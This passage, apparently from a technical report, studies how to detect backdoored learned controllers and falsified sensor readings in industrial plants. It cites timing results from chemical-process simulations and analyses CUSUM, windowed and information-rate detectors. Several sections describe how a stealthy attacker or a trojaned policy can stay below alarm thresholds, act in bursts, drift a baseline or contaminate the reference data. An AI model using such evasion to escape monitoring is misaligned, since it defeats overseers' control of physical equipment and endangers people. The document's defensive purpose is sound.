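Electrical equipment can be damaged in a fraction of a second. Protective relays usually have to disconnect a short circuit within a few cycles of the alternating current, or roughly a tenth of a second. Krotofil and Cárdenas mention control systems with such strict timing that an interruption of milliseconds amounts to a denial of service, although that limit applies to lost data rather than damage. A monitor that took 1,000 independent samples per second could detect a one-standard-deviation shift in about 48 milliseconds with one false alarm a year, but samples that close together are rarely independent. Only automatic protection can respond in the time left after the alarm.

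In the earlier power-grid example, a falsified frequency measurement pushed the grid below its critical frequency in 61 seconds. Krotofil and colleagues roughly estimate that a chemical reactor can burst within minutes, while a motor takes hours to burn out and centrifuges take days to wreck.

### Time to shutdown in the Tennessee Eastman process

The most detailed measurements come from simulations of the full Tennessee Eastman process in which sensor readings were falsified but the controllers contained no trojans. Krotofil and Cárdenas falsified one reading at a time and recorded how long the plant ran before it crossed a safety limit, such as a reactor pressure of 3,000 kPa or temperature of 175 °C, and shut down. To keep the attacks moderate, they set each false reading to the lowest or highest value from a run without an attack.

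Of the 32 attacks, 24 shut the plant down. The time to shutdown ranged from about 20 minutes to 8 hours, with a median of about 3.4 hours, and was under two hours in nine attacks.

| False reading | Limit the plant crossed | Time to shutdown (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor temperature too high | High reactor pressure | 0.3 |
| Feed of reactant C too low | High reactor pressure | 0.35 |
| Outflow from the stripper too low | Low stripper level | 1.1 |
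| Feed of reactant E too high | Low stripper level | 2.5 |
| Outflow from the separator too low | Low separator level | 7 |
| Reactor pressure too low | High reactor pressure | 8 |

The pressure rose quickly in one attack and slowly in another because the causes were different. The reaction rate depends exponentially on temperature, so a small temperature error has a large effect on pressure, and the purge valve is too small to counter a rapid rise. The plant can also cross a limit far from the falsified reading. A false feed measurement emptied the stripper, two vessels downstream of the reactor, and an operator would have had to trace the cause back from there.

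Larger falsifications can shut a plant down much sooner. When Krotofil and Cárdenas set the separator outflow reading to the end of its measuring range, the plant shut down in 8 minutes instead of about 7 hours. A trojan's payload can also drive the valves directly, rather than only through the controller's normal corrections to a falsified reading. Defenders against trojans would therefore probably have less time than the table shows.

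With slow sampling, detection can take up most of the time before damage. At the simulation's rate of 100 samples per hour, a CUSUM needs about 16 minutes to detect a shift of one standard deviation, assuming independent samples and one false alarm a year. The temperature attack takes 18 minutes, so the operator would have less than two minutes to respond. At 2,000 samples per hour, the rate Krotofil and colleagues used a year later, the delay would be about one minute if the samples were still independent. Composition readings would help little against such an attack because the analysers deliver their results 6 or 15 minutes late. The 2011 detector of Cárdenas and colleagues could take a couple of hours to raise an alarm. That was fast enough for a simplified version of the process, which needed at least ten hours to become unsafe, but would have been too slow for many of the attacks on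 the full version.

If an alarm comes in time, the plant can recover. When Krotofil and Cárdenas falsified the pressure reading for two hours and then paused the attack for eight, the controller brought the pressure back to normal within three hours.

### How the moment of attack changes the time

An attacker who blocks a sensor's signal leaves the controller with the last reading it received. Krotofil and Cárdenas froze the pressure reading for ten hours, starting at random times. The effect ranged from negligible to a complete shutdown, depending on when the freeze began.

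Krotofil and colleagues then studied how an attacker might choose when to strike. They simulated each case 50 times with different random noise, while the composition of a feed varied unpredictably. As a reference, they froze each reading at its most extreme value in the whole run, which an attacker could know only in hindsight. They compared this with rules an attacker could follow in real time. One, from the secretary problem of hiring the best of a series of candidates, is to observe for the first 37% of the available time and then strike at the first value that beats all earlier ones. Another is to strike at the first value more than two standard deviations from the mean. The table gives the average hours to shutdown.

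| Frozen reading | Best moment in hindsight | Secretary rule | Two-deviation rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripper outflow, high | 1.33 | 2.36 | 7.14 |
| Stripper outflow, low | 1.86 | 2.33 | 6.75 |
| Feed of reactant D, high | 3.69 | 3.85 | 6.36 |
| Feed of reactant C, low | 1.05 | 1.78 | 2.07 |

Best-case times to shutdown ranged from 39 minutes for attacks on the reactor temperature reading to 22 hours for attacks on the reading for the feed of reactant A, only five of which caused a shutdown. Without the feed disturbance, attacks on the feed of A reading never caused a shutdown, and attacks on three other readings took more than twice as long.

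An attacker using the secretary rule waited 27 hours on average before striking, and in 38% of cases no later value exceeded the early ones. A trojan avoids this problem because its trigger can be the vulnerable plant state itself, and it can stay dormant for years until that state occurs. The attacker still needs to know which state is vulnerable, and Krotofil and colleagues stress that their times apply only to one control scheme.

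The experiment probably overstates how much timing would matter to a trojan, because its false value depends on the moment of freezing, while a trojan's payload can choose its own commands at any time. The distance to the safety limit matters for any attack. At the same rate of rise, a reactor running 20 kPa below its pressure limit reaches that limit in a fifth of the time it takes one running 100 kPa below. Operating costs are lowest close to the limit, and Krotofil and Cárdenas cite an estimate that a 100 kPa margin raises them by 5%.

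### Tests built for a deadline

CUSUM minimises the worst-case average delay, but many alarms can still come late when the average delay is short. In *Sequential Detection of Transient Changes*, Nikiforov, Fillatre and Guépié count any alarm after the change has ended as a missed detection. Their criterion minimises the worst-case probability of a miss, subject to a limit on the probability of a false alarm within a given period. The same criterion applies to a lasting change that must be detected by a fixed deadline. The three used it to monitor drinking-water networks. In *Sequential detection of transient changes in stochastic-dynamical systems*, Do, Fillatre and Nikiforov (2015) applied the approach to attacks that steal water from a reservoir.

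The first version of the test was a CUSUM limited to a window of recent data. When Guépié, Fillatre and Nikiforov (2017), in *Detecting a Suddenly Arriving Dynamic Profile*, optimised this kind of test for the new criterion, it became a finite moving average. At each step, the monitor adds up the log-likelihood ratios of the last L samples, where L is the deadline, and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold. For a Gaussian shift of d standard deviations, Egea-Roca, Guépié and colleagues (2022), in *Two Strategies in Transient Change Detection*, give the bound

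probability of a miss ≤ Φ(c − d·√L)

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, and c is the threshold a single-sample test would need for the same false-alarm rate. For one sample a second and one false alarm a year, c is about 5.4. If d = 1, the chance of a miss is at most 1% with a 60-second deadline and at most 47% with a 30-second deadline.

In the worked time budget, a shift of 0.12 only just meets the condition on average. It leaves about 2,440 seconds for detection, with a bound of about 30% on the probability of a miss. For a 99% chance of stopping the payload in time, the shift must be between about 0.21 and 4.8. An engineer who plans with average delays will therefore overestimate the protection against small payloads.

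The moving average can be only modestly better than CUSUM. With d = 1 and a 60-second deadline, a CUSUM calibrated to one false alarm a year would miss only roughly 2% of changes. The moving average also requires a known deadline, which in the example depends on the payload's unknown size. The monitor could run several windows side by side, each with a slightly stricter threshold to keep the total false-alarm rate the same. Egea-Roca and colleagues note that nobody has found the optimal test for this criterion in general. For a deadline of a single sample, however, the optimal test is the single-sample limit, which performs badly against small lasting shifts.

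Egea-Roca and colleagues also analyse a simpler test, which divides the data into separate blocks and makes one decision per block. It suits equipment that transmits data in batches. When false alarms must be rare, the best block length is half the deadline, so that at least one full block fits between the change and the deadline wherever the change falls. However, the test then uses only about half the available evidence. In an example from aircraft navigation, the monitor has 6 seconds to detect a faulty satellite signal and may miss at most 8 faults in 10,000. The moving average meets this requirement for faults of at least 3.4 standard deviations, and the block test for faults of at least 4.7.

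### Deadlines that follow the plant's state

The time to damage depends on how close the plant already is to its limit, so some detectors recompute the deadline for raising an alarm as they run. Their developers tested them on falsified sensor readings in vehicles and small simulated systems, using controllers that were not compromised.

In *Real-Time Adaptive Sensor Attack Detection in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, Akowuah and Kong estimate the deadline by finding each sensor's fastest rise and fall in past data, then projecting the current reading forward at that speed until it would become unsafe. A lookup table then gives an allowance at which CUSUM detected test attacks within that time. In 2.5 hours of recorded driving data with simulated attacks, raising the allowance from 0.2 to 0.8 lengthened the detection delay for replayed sensor data from 0.42 to 4.63 seconds. With no allowance,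 false alarms were very frequent.

The projection formula needs correcting before use. It multiplies the current reading by a growth factor, but the rate it uses is an absolute change per second, so the projected change should be added to the reading. More importantly, a payload can move the plant faster than anything in the records, which would make the estimated deadline too late.

In *Adaptive Window-Based Sensor Attack Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) avoid this by calculating every state the plant could reach, given any command within the actuator's limits and any disturbance up to a fixed bound. The deadline is the last step before any of those states is unsafe. In the one-variable plant from earlier sections, suppose commands can range from −4 to 4, disturbances stay within 3 and the plant is unsafe above 20. Starting from x = 0, the plant could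 pass 20 at the fourth step, so the deadline is three steps. Starting from x = 10, it is one step. These deadlines are cautious because they assume the worst disturbance at every step. Without any disturbance, the largest payload would need seven steps to pass 20 from 0 and four from 10.

The detector averages the size of the residuals over an adaptive window, which is as long as the deadline. When the deadline shortens, it also rechecks older readings that would otherwise drop out of the window unexamined. Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 simulations, covering five systems and three kinds of attack. A fixed window missed the deadline in 1,132 of them and the adaptive window in 96, of which 76 came from a single combination of system and attack. The adaptive window also raised more false alarms, exceeding the accepted rate in 478 runs, compared with 224 for the fixed window.

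The deadline calculation carries over to trojans because it assumes nothing about how the controller behaves. The residual is computed from the issued command, so it misses payloads that the network itself computes. A defender could keep the calculation but apply it to the gap between the command and the reference instead of to the residual.

Shortening the window may be unnecessary when the gap between the controller's command and the reference is large. The deadlines are shortest for the largest payloads, which are also the easiest to detect. In the one-variable plant at x = 0, a payload that issues the maximum command differs from the reference by 4. If the reference error has a standard deviation of 0.5, this gap is eight standard deviations, which is enough to trigger an alarm at the first step. A generalised likelihood-ratio test, or several windows of different lengths, would detect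 such a payload quickly and could still accumulate evidence of a smaller one over more steps. The adaptive window is more useful when the noise in the residual is much larger than the command gap.

An alarm just before the plant becomes unsafe may still be too late to save it. In *Recovery-Guaranteed Sensor Attack Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Xu, Chen and colleagues present a detector that checks at every step whether a recovery controller could still bring the system back without entering the unsafe region, and whether this will remain possible for the next three steps. If the margin shrinks, the detector lowers its alarm threshold. In 100 simulations of each of nine cases, it always kept this margin. An ordinary CUSUM failed to keep it in 37 to 77 runs per case, and a fixed window in 59 to 95. On a small wheeled vehicle, the recovery succeeded with their detector, but with a fixed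 window, the vehicle hit an obstacle after the alarm.

Their false-positive rates were between 1.2% and 8.3%, often lower than those of the other two detectors. If these rates are per control step, even 1.2% would mean a false alarm about every 83 seconds on average in a plant with one step per second. When Xu and colleagues quadrupled the noise and halved the size of the target region, the false-positive rate rose from zero to 53%.

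### Automatic fallback and false trips

An automatic response removes the operator's delay, but it also acts on every false alarm. Suppose a plant has 200 monitored loops with one false alarm each per year. If every alarm shut the plant down, it would stop about four times a week. If each alarm instead switched only its own loop to a fallback PID controller for half an hour, the loops would spend less than 0.01% of their time in fallback. Even if one loop in a thousand had a trojan that fired in a given year, there would be about 1,000 false alarms for every true one, so the automatic response has to cause little disruption.

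A response that disrupts the plant little also allows a lower threshold, but this shortens the delay only slightly, because the delay depends only on the logarithm of the false-alarm rate. If the operators in the worked time budget accept one false alarm a week instead of one a year, the smallest payload the monitor can stop falls from 0.12 to 0.09, and the largest hardly changes. Replacing the 60-second human response with a one-second handover helps far more against large payloads.

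The fallback controller has to keep the plant stable from whatever state the plant is in when the trigger occurs. It should also track the valve positions while on standby so that the handover doesn't jolt the plant. After the handover, the learned controller should stay off until someone has investigated, because if the trigger is still present, the payload would resume. An attacker who can provoke false alarms could force the plant into fallback, which is another reason to make sure the fallback controller can run the plant safely.

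Override controllers can respond to an attack without detecting it. They take over a valve only when the process would otherwise cross a limit. Krotofil and Cárdenas point out that losing the feed of reactant A shuts down their Tennessee Eastman model in less than eight hours, and that most published control designs for the process add overrides to deal with this. An override rarely intervenes unnecessarily while the plant is far from its limits, but it does nothing about a payload that keeps the process within them.

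Official guidance supports both human control and a safe way to fail. Nine security agencies in seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which covers AI in the systems that run physical equipment. CISA warns that process models can drift over time and that AI can lead to safety processes being bypassed. According to Inside Telecom's *CISA, Five Eyes Partners Guidance on AI Integration in OT Systems*, the agencies want failsafe mechanisms that let AI systems "fail gracefully without disrupting critical operations", and human-in-the-loop procedures that stop a model from taking potentially dangerous actions on its own. SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems* reports that the guidance also recommends anomaly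 detection and behavioural analytics to recognise problems with models.

Human approval of each risky action is practical for a column that needs an adjustment every 15 minutes, but for a loop that issues a command every second, people can only set the limits in advance and leave the first response to a fallback controller or an interlock.

The fallback may also have to run long after the emergency ends, while engineers find the trojan and train and test a replacement controller. Manual operation often can't last that long. The technology blog The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security*, cites a SANS Institute survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. Running one loop by hand is easier than running a whole organisation that way, but a plant with learned controllers in many loops may have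 to switch them all off if they came from the same supplier. It would then need conventional controllers that can run it for weeks.

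## How much harm can be done without an alarm

The delays calculated so far are for a payload designed without regard to the monitor. A designer who expects a monitor can keep the payload weak enough to stay below the alarm threshold, so there is no detection delay to measure. A defender can still calculate how much harm such a payload could do and choose the monitor that allows the least harm. Most of the evidence comes from studies of falsified sensor readings and commands in control systems. Only one of the studies below involves a backdoored policy, and it did not include a detector.

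### Why a detection rate is not enough

Urbina and colleagues ran attacks on a room-sized water-treatment testbed. One stage doses acid to control the pH, and water below pH 5 damages the filter membranes. They falsified the pH reading in one attack and kept the acid pump running in another. A CUSUM on the residuals of a linear model detected all the attacks, including several random ones. They then assumed an attacker who knew the model, the test and the threshold, and kept the CUSUM statistic just below that threshold. Against a detector using a linear model, this attacker could push the pH below 5 in less than three minutes without an alarm.

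A detection rate depends on which attacks the tester tries. The usual way to compare detectors is to plot the detection rate against the false-alarm rate, but an attacker who adapts to every threshold is never detected, so the plot cannot show which detector is better. Urbina and colleagues propose plotting the largest deviation per unit of time that an undetected attack can cause (vertical axis) against the average time between false alarms (horizontal axis). Each threshold gives one point, and the better detector has the lower curve.

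No single test setup measures both false alarms and damage well. Records from a working plant are best for measuring false alarms, but nobody can attack a working plant to measure the damage. Simulations allow any attack but give unrealistic false-alarm rates. A testbed is a compromise, but it still rules out attacks that would break its pumps.

### Tests with and without memory

A memoryless test with threshold τ tolerates a residual of τ at every step. CUSUM tolerates a large residual only until its sum reaches the threshold. After that, the residual can't average more than the allowance without an alarm. The difference is large in a tank, where errors in the level add up from one step to the next.

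The water in the testbed's tank normally stops rising at 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres. Urbina and colleagues ran 20 undetected attacks of about 40 minutes each. With the memoryless test, the attacker could spill a large amount of water unless the threshold was so low that false alarms were very frequent. CUSUM prevented a spill while raising one false alarm every 170 minutes, or more than eight a day. That rate is estimated from only about three false alarms in an eight-hour record.

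CUSUM also allowed less undetected deviation than the memoryless test on network data from a large American water utility and in a simulation of power-grid frequency control. The memoryless test did better only in the grid simulation, at settings that gave a false alarm about every 2.4 seconds. In the same simulation, a model that included the commands limited the deviation about ten times better than one that used past readings alone. At the utility, using a closely correlated signal to help predict another reduced the undetected deviation, assuming the attacker controlled only one of the two.

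The controller's design also affected the result in the grid simulation, where the attacker altered commands on their way to the generators. A controller that responded only to the present error let the frequency deviation persist. One that also accumulated past errors brought the frequency back to normal, although the temporary deviation could still be large. If the controller itself contained the trojan, a separate controller would have to make this correction.

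The issued-command residual cannot detect a payload that the network itself computes, so the undetected harm on this plot would be limited only by what the actuators can do. The harm metric becomes useful again if the monitor tests the difference between the issued command and the command a reference policy would give.

### Bounds from zero-alarm analysis

Murguia and Ruths calculate the worst case for falsified sensor readings. Their zero-alarm attacker knows the plant model, the filter and every measurement, and never lets the test statistic exceed its threshold. Under a chi-squared test with limit α, the scaled residual can then have a size of up to √α at every step. Under CUSUM with allowance b, it can have a size of √b at every step after the first. The long-run bounds on the error in the estimated plant state therefore differ by a factor of

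√(α / b)

CUSUM's threshold doesn't appear in this ratio because it affects only the first step, and the effect of that step fades over time in a stable plant. In the simulated reactor with three sensors and a 2% false-alarm rate, α was 9.83 and b was 6, so the bound under the chi-squared test was 1.28 times as large as under CUSUM.

The advantage grows as false alarms become rarer, because α has to rise while b can stay the same. For three sensors, one sample per second and one false alarm a year, α is about 38. The factor is then 2.5 with b = 6, and 3.3 with b = 3.45, the allowance that suits a one-standard-deviation shift in one sensor.

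The bound assumes that the plant is stable without feedback, since otherwise a tolerated residual can make the estimation error grow without limit. It also assumes that the attacker knows the current value of the CUSUM sum, which the monitor never has to transmit. Murguia and Ruths regard this as an inherent advantage of tests with memory. The advantage should be larger against a trojan, because a payload trained before the defender chose the monitor cannot be tailored to its threshold. That is a reason to keep the reference policy and the monitor's settings from the controller's supplier, although the defender must then tune them without the supplier's help.

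The review *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* generalises such calculations as the problem of finding the largest loss of performance possible while the detector's statistic stays below its threshold. Standard optimisation software can solve this problem for many linear systems. If the largest loss is infinite, the system has a critical weakness that no choice of threshold will fix.

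The review's example is a chain of seven water tanks with a detector on the first. A false actuator signal disturbs the sixth tank considerably while the first stays within its limit. The defender would have to measure something closer to where the harm occurs.

According to the review, an attacker in a standard 14-node power grid needs two to six actuators for an attack that leaves no trace in the residual, depending on which generator the attacker targets. A learned controller that coordinates several actuators could give an attacker control of all of them at once.

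### The same calculation for a command monitor

The one-variable plant from earlier sections shows how these bounds apply to a trojan. Its commands range from −4 to 4, and it becomes unsafe when x exceeds 20. With no monitor, a payload that always issues the largest command drives x towards 40.

The earlier CUSUM on the gap between command and reference was designed for a payload of 0.5, with a reference error of 0.5 and one false alarm a year. Its allowance is 0.25, so a payload that never raises an alarm can sustain a gap of 0.25, which shifts x by 0.25/0.6, or 0.42. The payload can also produce a larger gap for a short time, as long as the CUSUM stays below its threshold. The table compares this test with a limit on single gaps and with a combination of the two. It leaves out the plant's own noise.

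| Monitor | Largest brief rise in x | Largest lasting rise in x |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 |
| Single-sample limit | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| CUSUM | 7.2 | 0.42 |
| Both, sharing the false alarms | 4.4 | 0.42 |

CUSUM is much better against lasting harm but worse against a short burst. If both tests are used, each may cause only half of the allowed false alarms, which lengthens the CUSUM delay for the design payload only slightly, from about 35 to 36 seconds.

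These figures are worst cases, because the payload has to match the reference policy exactly, including its errors. A payload that adds 0.25 to every benign command would cause an alarm after about six minutes, when random errors push the sum over the threshold. One that adds 0.05 would run for about three months on average before an alarm, but would raise x by only 0.08.

### Four detectors on a real robot

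*Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes* (Porter, Joshi and colleagues, 2018) compared the chi-squared test, CUSUM, an exponentially weighted average and dynamic watermarking. In watermarking, the defender adds a small secret random signal to each command and checks that the readings respond to it. All the attacks in the comparison falsified measurements.

In simulation, the volume of all the estimation errors an attacker could cause without an alarm was comparable for the four detectors at equal false-alarm rates. Murguia and Ruths found an advantage for CUSUM, but their long-run bound leaves out errors from short, large residuals. The volume includes these errors, and CUSUM tolerates such residuals more readily.

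The hardware test used a Segway robot that followed a straight path down a hallway. One attack added random noise to the measurements, and the other replaced them with the output of a simulated robot that behaved normally. Each attack had ten runs with the watermark and ten without. The table shows the share of time steps with an alarm, across false-alarm rates of 1% to 5% and several settings of each detector.

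| Detector | Added noise | Simulated measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 47–69% | 0–3% |
| CUSUM | 51–99% | 0% |
| Weighted average | 32–62% | 0–3% |
| Dynamic watermarking | 100% | 95–100% |

Only watermarking detected the second attack, because the simulated measurements did not contain the secret signal. Watermarking also made the driving less accurate, raising the average position error from 2.6 to 5.1 centimetres.

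Watermarking would probably not detect a trojan's payload, because the sensor readings are accurate and the plant responds to the watermark as it should, whatever command the network outputs. Watermarking could still expose an attacker who replaces the readings to trigger the trojan.

With an allowance of 15, Porter and colleagues had to raise the robot's CUSUM threshold from 51 to 1,536 to reduce the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1%. A small increase would have been enough if the residuals had been independent and Gaussian, so a few stretches of poor prediction presumably dominated the sum. At the higher threshold, a zero-alarm attacker could produce a single residual of about 39 standard deviations, compared with 4.6 under the chi-squared test. Poor prediction in normal operation therefore increases the harm an attacker can do unnoticed, which makes the case for adding a single-sample limit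 stronger on real hardware than in theory.

### Trading harm against the information rate

Zero-alarm analysis covers only one detector, and another test may detect what that detector misses. For example, a payload that holds the command gap at exactly 0.25 never sets off the CUSUM above, but a test of the gap's variance would soon detect that the usual errors had disappeared. The delay bound ln T / I, where I is the information rate, applies to all tests.

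Russo and Proutiere use this limit to analyse attacks on a Markov decision process in which the attacker replaces the command on its way to the plant. The defender sees the plant's state and the original command, but not the replacement. The information rate is the average divergence between the distribution of the next state under the replacement and its distribution under the original command.

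They argue that limiting the size of the change to a command does not make an attack hard to detect, because detection also depends on how the plant responds. A small change in a plant with little noise can be easier to detect than a larger change in a noisy one. They instead limit the information rate and find the greatest loss of performance within that limit. A defender can also choose a loss and find the lowest information rate at which an attacker could cause it. That rate shows how hard such an attack would be to detect, and the defender can use it to compare control policies.

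The exact problem is difficult, so Russo and Proutiere replace the information rate with an upper bound, which turns the problem into a linear program. The true minimum rate may be lower than the program's answer, so detection may take longer than the delay calculated from that answer.

The approach was tested on a simulated inventory, where a policy orders stock to meet uncertain demand. Among attacks that caused similar losses, the one designed to limit information took roughly three times as long to detect as the one that limited only the size of the change. The first attack's information rate was capped at 0.21, which gives a detection delay of about 82 seconds at one step per second and one false alarm a year. A third attack, which always made the same change in the same situation, had a rate of about 0.56, which gives a delay of about 31 seconds.

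For linear systems with Gaussian noise, a randomised attack can provably achieve a better balance of harm and stealth than a deterministic one. Stealth also limits the harm, because an attack that makes the control loop unstable can't stay hidden. In a two-variable example, giving more weight to harm brought the loop closer to instability and raised the information rate.

Their formulas do not carry over to a trojan directly. Their likelihood ratio tests the plant's response to the logged command, so it is blind to a trojan, whose payload acts before the command channel. The defender has to replace their information rate with the average divergence between the payload's commands and those of the reference policy:

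I = average over the states visited of KL( π₁(· | s), π₀(· | s) )

Here π₀ is the reference policy, π₁ is the payload and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a plant with finitely many states and commands, finding the lowest I for a given average loss is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve. In the one-variable plant, a constant payload that raises the average of x by h has an information rate of 0.72h². At one false alarm a year, a CUSUM designed for this payload detects it in about 24/h² seconds. A rise of 1 stays hidden for about 24 seconds, and a rise of 0.1 for about 40 minutes. These figures come from derivations and depend on having a reference policy with known errors.

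### A backdoor planned under stealth constraints

Wei and colleagues study an attacker who designs a backdoor policy and its trigger together. Two constraints keep the attack hidden. The bound d, described earlier, limits how much the trigger may change the probability of any next state. The policy must also achieve at least a fraction 1 − ε of the best possible reward when the trigger is absent.

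The case study is a simulated robot on a six-by-six grid. It earns 20 for reaching one kind of target and 2 for another, and loses 10 if it enters a trap. Each move normally has an 80% chance of going in the intended direction and a 10% chance of slipping to each side. The attacker sees the robot's position 80% of the time and can set the chance of slipping to each side to 0 or 30%.

With ε = 0.2, the policy's average discounted reward was 13.49 without the trigger and 1.27 with it. With ε = 0, the policy had to be fully optimal in normal operation, and the trigger still cut its reward to 7.67. Strict performance tests before deployment would therefore have limited the damage but not prevented it. Such tests are slow because a small shortfall in reward takes many runs to measure.

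The disturbance was larger than the stated limit of d = 0.2. When the chance of slipping to each side rises from 10% to 30%, the chance of the intended move falls from 80% to 40%, a change of 0.4. Wei and colleagues ran no detector, but this disturbance has an information rate of about 0.38 per move, so a CUSUM with one false alarm in 10,000 moves would detect it after about 24 moves. By then, a robot on such a small grid may well have reached a target or a trap. A plant that runs continuously would give the monitor more time.

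### Short bursts, slow drift and a contaminated baseline

A payload can act briefly and then pause, and a short enough burst passes BehaviorGuard's five-in-a-row rule without triggering a correction. Yu and colleagues leave attackers who adapt to the monitor to future work. CUSUM keeps evidence through a short pause but loses it during a long one. Defenders can run several tests side by side: a single-sample limit for large bursts, a CUSUM for moderate payloads, and a second CUSUM with a smaller allowance for weak, repeated ones. If three tests share one false alarm a year, the delay for a one-deviation shift rises from 35 to 37 seconds. The smaller allowance is a more serious problem, because it makes the second CUSUM sensitive to lasting errors in the reference policy.

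Limiting how fast an actuator may move also reduces the harm from a burst and requires no detection, but it slows the controller's response to real disturbances.

A payload can slowly shift a self-updating baseline without raising an alarm. It can shift the baseline only as far as the tolerance in the comparison with the commissioning baseline, described earlier, so that tolerance limits the undetected harm from slow drift. A tighter tolerance lowers the limit but leads to more reviews.

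The trigger may also have fired while the defender was recording the baseline. Suppose the payload in the one-variable plant was active for 10% of that time. The recorded gap then averages 0.05 instead of zero, and its standard deviation is slightly too high. A test built on these figures would take about 47 seconds instead of 35 to detect the payload. If the payload was active for half of the recording, detection would take almost three minutes.

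The damage is much greater if the defender fits a flexible model to the records and uses it as the reference policy. The model can learn the payload as the normal response to the trigger, even from a few examples. The controller's actions then match the reference policy whenever the trigger returns, so no threshold can detect the payload.

Using medians instead of averages limits the influence of a brief activation, but for Gaussian data a median needs about 57% more records for the same precision. Medians also do not stop a flexible model from learning the payload. A reference built without the suspect records is safer, such as an older PID loop or a model fitted to data from before the learned controller was installed. Such a reference will usually match the benign controller less closely, which slows detection.
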